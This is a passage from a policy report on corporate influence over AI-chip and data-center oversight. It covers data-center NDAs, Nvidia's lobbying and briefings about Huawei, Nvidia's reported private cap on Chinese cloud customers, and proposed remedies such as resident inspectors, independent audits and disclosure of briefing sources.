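Public-records laws do not always overcome this secrecy. When the Roanoke Rambler, a Virginia news outlet, requested the water contracts for a planned Google site in Botetourt County, the local water authority blacked out how much water the site would use, WVTF reported in *Data center water fight spotlights non-disclosure agreements* (2026). The authority released the figures only after months and thousands of dollars in legal bills, according to a report collected by the Virginia Coalition for Open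 Government. The Franklin News-Post reported that officials in Orange County, Virginia, at first withheld the NDAs themselves, citing an exemption for proprietary information that a company supplies under a promise of confidentiality.

Wes Cummins, the chief executive of the data center developer Applied Digital, told NPR that nondisclosure agreements (NDAs) protect local officials from accidentally breaking insider-trading law, because news of a possible site can move his company's share price. Applied Digital is building a data center in Rapides Parish, Louisiana. Its first phase is 300 megawatts, enough for about 200,000 chips at Colossus's ratio of chips to power. At least five state senators and every member of the board that negotiated the deal signed NDAs. Residents heard rumors for months but could not get details.

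Louisiana's economic development secretary, Susan Bourgeois, told NPR that without NDAs "our work, frankly, just doesn't happen." But West Feliciana Parish, also in Louisiana, attracted a $10 billion data center without NDAs and posted the water, power and land agreements on its website, though not every developer would accept those terms. The parish president, Kenny Havard, thinks secrecy is justified only when a company shares proprietary information.

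Companies have begun promising to stop using nondisclosure agreements (NDAs) with local governments. Microsoft did so in March 2026, Amazon in October and OpenAI in November, according to Saxena (2026), in *Nondisclosure Agreements Are Routine. Why Are They Controversial for Data Centers?*. Google had joined them by November 12, according to Focal News' *Amazon, Microsoft, Google to end NDAs with local governments on data centers* (2026). Amazon's promise applies only to new agreements, and the pledges do not always cover partners or contractors. An OpenAI project in Wisconsin is still covered by two agreements that its partners signed with a state agency.

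There is little evidence that NDAs have hidden anything from BIS or EIA, which can ask a developer directly. But NDAs do deprive federal officials of a way to check the answer. Researchers track data centers using local permits and similar documents, and an agency that doubted an operator's figures could do the same.

### Supplying the analysis: Nvidia and Huawei

In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia to stop selling China the H20, a chip it had designed to comply with earlier export limits. On May 1 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and other company executives met privately with the House Foreign Affairs Committee. According to a senior committee staff member quoted in Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Nvidia* (2025), they discussed the Chinese company Huawei's growing abilities and how limits on Nvidia could make Huawei's AI chips more competitive.

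The argument is that Chinese developers who cannot buy Nvidia chips will buy Huawei's and adapt their models to them. If one of those models is free to download and becomes popular, users in other countries will want the chips it runs best on. As an example, the staff member said that if the Chinese developer DeepSeek had trained its R1 model on Huawei chips, there would have been a risk of worldwide demand for them.

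Nvidia is a useful source because it competes with Huawei for the same customers and knows more than most officials about how the two companies' chips compare. It is also an unreliable one because it wanted to sell H20s to Chinese buyers, who had been increasing their orders. Nvidia's public description of the meeting mentioned American manufacturing and AI as national infrastructure, but not Huawei.

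Officials could check part of Nvidia's argument. Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Even if each had matched an H100, they would have made up about 1% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so Huawei was unlikely to supply many foreign customers soon. But Nvidia was talking about later years, when Huawei might have more factories and better software, and nobody can audit that forecast. As with the unverifiable claims in Crawford and Sobel's model, officials could learn something from the forecast's direction but not from its size.

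US policy then shifted in Nvidia's favor. In August 2025 the White House announced that Nvidia and AMD could sell certain chips in China if they gave the government 15% of the revenue, and the H200 decision followed in January 2026. The briefings may have contributed, but there are other explanations. The government stood to collect money from the sales. The Korea Times' *US lawmaker says Nvidia chief acknowledged some chips 'diverted' to China* (2026) reports that Gregory Meeks, the Foreign Affairs Committee's top Democrat, said the administration had solicited a $25 million gift from Nvidia for the White House ballroom, and that approval of H200 sales came within a couple of months of it. But the committee that heard the Huawei argument in May 2025 voted unanimously for the Chip Security Act ten months later.

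In December 2025, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang met privately with Republicans on the Senate Banking Committee, after telling reporters that export restrictions had not slowed China's progress in AI. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican on the committee, skipped the meeting and said he did not consider Huang "an objective, credible source" on whether to sell chips to China, according to AP's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Visits Republicans* (2025). Senator Mike Rounds, who attended, called it "a very healthy discussion." Democrats, the senators most likely to challenge Huang's claims, were not invited.

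### Private rules in place of public ones

In the summer of 2026, before BIS wrote its remote-access rule, Nvidia reportedly set its own by telling cloud companies to sell no more than 49% of their services to Chinese customers. The Financial Times reported this on November 3, citing five people familiar with the matter, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia caps Chinese cloud customers at 49%, FT reports* (2026). Nvidia has neither confirmed nor denied it. Its sales staff apparently passed on the rule by word of mouth, and it applies worldwide but only to new contracts.

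Nobody has published the text of the rule, so officials cannot tell what its 49% limit on Chinese business is a share of. Most reports describe a share of services, but TechRadar's *Nvidia reportedly tells data center customers to trim exposure* describes a share of revenue. Suppose a cloud company rents 6,000 of its 10,000 chips to a Chinese customer at a bulk rate of $1.50 an hour per chip and the other 4,000 elsewhere at $3. The Chinese customer would use 60% of the chips but provide only 43% of the revenue, so the company would exceed the limit if it applied to services but not if it applied to revenue.

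A private rule also affects who holds the information. To comply, a cloud company has to work out which of its customers are Chinese and how much they rent, which is much of what BIS wants to know. If it reported this at all, it would report it to Nvidia rather than BIS. Nvidia has also reviewed its buyers in Singapore, Malaysia and Japan, and more than half of its previous customers failed the first round, according to The Standard's *Nvidia halves Asia buyer list in China chip crackdown FT reports*. The list of companies that failed, and why, would be valuable to BIS because those companies can still try other sellers.

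An industry sometimes adopts a mild rule to persuade a government that it does not need a strict one. If that was Nvidia's aim, it failed, because BIS issued its own rule with a far lower limit about two weeks after the Financial Times report. The reported cap may still have reduced Chinese rentals before the BIS rule. A Singapore cloud provider told the Financial Times that the cap would "definitely hurt business" if Nvidia enforced it strictly.

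### Lobbying over reporting duties

Companies can also oppose reporting requirements, as trade groups did openly in 2025 over the Chip Security Act. At the December 2026 hearing, Senator Elizabeth Warren said that when Congress tried to restrict chip sales to China in the previous year's defense bill, Nvidia's Huang "lobbied hard to kill those provisions and he won," according to the transcript published by Hendrix. The best-known provision, the GAIN AI Act, would have required chipmakers to offer their chips to American buyers first and certify that they had done so. Huang opposed it publicly, and Congress left it out.

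Warren is one of Nvidia's harshest critics, and her statement does not establish why Congress dropped the provision. The White House also opposed it, and congressional leaders cut many proposals from a defense bill to get it passed. Nvidia's opposition also did not succeed for long. In December 2026, after a scandal had damaged Nvidia's standing with both parties, congressional leaders agreed to attach three chip bills to the new defense bill.

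### Where the influence is shown

The table applies the test of influence to cases from the chip, cloud and data-center industries.

| Case | What companies did | What happened next | Is the link shown? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip questionnaire, 2021 | Chipmakers objected to naming customers | Commerce accepted figures by industry | Yes |
| Cryptocurrency survey, 2024 | Miners sued | EIA agreed to destroy the answers | Yes |
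| South Bend data centers | Had local staff sign NDAs | Staff could not answer elected officials | Yes, by those officials' account |
| EU database, 2024 | Operators asked for confidentiality | The Commission kept figures for each site secret | Inferred |
| Huawei briefings, 2025 | Nvidia warned of a stronger Huawei | The White House allowed more sales to China | Inferred |
| Defense bill, 2025 | Nvidia opposed a chip provision | Congress left it out | Alleged by Warren |

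Companies had the clearest effect when they refused, sued or relied on a contract. The effect of persuasion is harder to see, partly because it happens in closed meetings and officials who accept an argument rarely say where it came from. Where company influence is only inferred, it could therefore be greater than anyone can prove, or there could have been none.

### Why officials still need the companies

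Officials who keep companies at a distance can write bad rules. In October 2022 BIS restricted AI chips partly by how fast they exchanged data with one another. Within weeks Nvidia offered the A800, a version of its A100 with links slow enough to meet the limit. An engineer from almost any chip company could have warned BIS that this was possible. BIS dropped the test a year later.

Companies also have different interests, which gives officials a choice of advisers. Microsoft, a large buyer of Nvidia chips, publicly supported the GAIN AI Act, which Nvidia opposed. Gigabyte, which makes servers with Nvidia chips, traced the rack found in Shanghai and published the result the day before Huang testified to the House.

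Investors and their regulators sometimes force companies to correct their disclosures. In 2022 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) fined Nvidia $5.5 million for failing to adequately disclose how much of its growth came from cryptocurrency miners, who had been buying many of the chips it sold for gaming. Export officials now also want to know who is really using Nvidia's chips. But the fine came more than four years after the sales, and the SEC acted because investors had been misled about revenue. It would have had no obvious reason to pursue a misleading statement about a data center in Malaysia that did not affect revenue.

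Better information helps only if officials act on it. American officials saw unopened boxes at a Megaspeed subsidiary about eight months before they asked Nvidia for its sales records. Warren says the Commerce Department "reportedly muzzled" its own investigators, and the department's leaders have not yet answered that claim under oath. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick is due to give an interview to congressional investigators on December 17, according to AP's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang faces a widening inquiry as livid lawmakers demand answers*.

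The White House has also tried to affect what Nvidia's board and Congress heard. Huang testified that Vice President JD Vance had offered to assure the board that his return as chief executive would pose no national security risk, according to Business Today's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces bipartisan Senate fury over chip smuggling*. Meeks said the White House sent Huang a memo before his House interview reminding him to be "thoughtful" in his answers. Neither account proves that anyone hid evidence, but they suggest that the administration's problem was not only that Nvidia had better information.

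### Remedies

Inspectors would help most when a company chooses what to measure or tell officials. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two resident inspectors at every operating nuclear power plant. If the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) placed two officers at each of the ten largest sellers of AI chips and servers, it would need 20 people, about 7% of its current enforcement positions. The officers could see blocked visits, failed customer reviews and "no sell" lists at the same time as the seller, but they would not see what the seller did not know. They might also grow too sympathetic to their hosts, which is why the nuclear regulator limits how long an inspector can stay at one plant.

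Audits would make it harder for companies to mislead officials through definitions or selective coverage. An auditor could compare sales records with Fleet Intelligence data and site visits, and report how many of the chips sold appeared in neither. Companies normally choose and pay their own auditors, which weakens the check. BIS could choose the auditor and bill the company, or at least require the independence it already requires of laboratories that test H200s. Audits cannot verify forecasts, such as Nvidia's about Huawei.

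Disclosing sources suits that kind of claim better. The Commerce Department did this in 2022 when it credited its chart of factory use to the Semiconductor Industry Association. Congressional committees could also publish who briefed them and what they claimed, leaving out trade secrets. Some companies would then say less in private. Disclosure also doesn't show whether a claim is true, but it gives rivals a chance to respond.

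Officials would depend less on any one company if they got information from several competing suppliers. BIS could ask Nvidia, the server makers and the cloud companies the same question separately and compare the answers. It could also ask foreign governments. Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said American authorities "can always check with the government" there about chips, according to The Vanguard USA (2026). He also said that Malaysia had no plans to investigate Speedmatrix, so his government is not a neutral source either. Comparison fails when suppliers draw on the same data, as Epoch AI did when it used Nvidia's count of Megaspeed's chips. It also fails when they all want the same answer, and nearly every exporter would prefer a higher limit on sales.

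Local secrecy about data centers needs a different remedy. In August 2026 Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, banned NDAs on data-center projects for the agencies he oversees. Lawmakers in at least ten states have proposed restrictions or bans, according to *The Secret Data Center Buildout*, which Noël wrote for the advocacy group Public Citizen. Noël also wants fines for officials who sign NDAs and a requirement to publish each project's owner, size and expected water and energy use. A ban alone would leave exemptions like Virginia's in place, so a company could still mark its power demand as proprietary. AI Now Institute's *Ban Nondisclosure Agreements (NDAs) in Economic Development* describes another approach, in which agreements expire and the details become public before officials vote. That would let developers compare sites privately and still give residents time to object.

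Private rules are easier to deal with. BIS could require a seller to file a written copy of any customer limit the seller presents as part of its export compliance, along with the names of customers that do not meet it. Competitors would not need to see either one.

Officials can test the technical claims that companies make when they lobby against reporting duties. When an industry group says that chip tracking may be infeasible, the Commerce Department could rent a few hundred chips in several countries, run a timing check on them and publish the results before it writes the rule. No agency can stop the lobbying itself, and it would be wrong to try, since some duties are badly designed.
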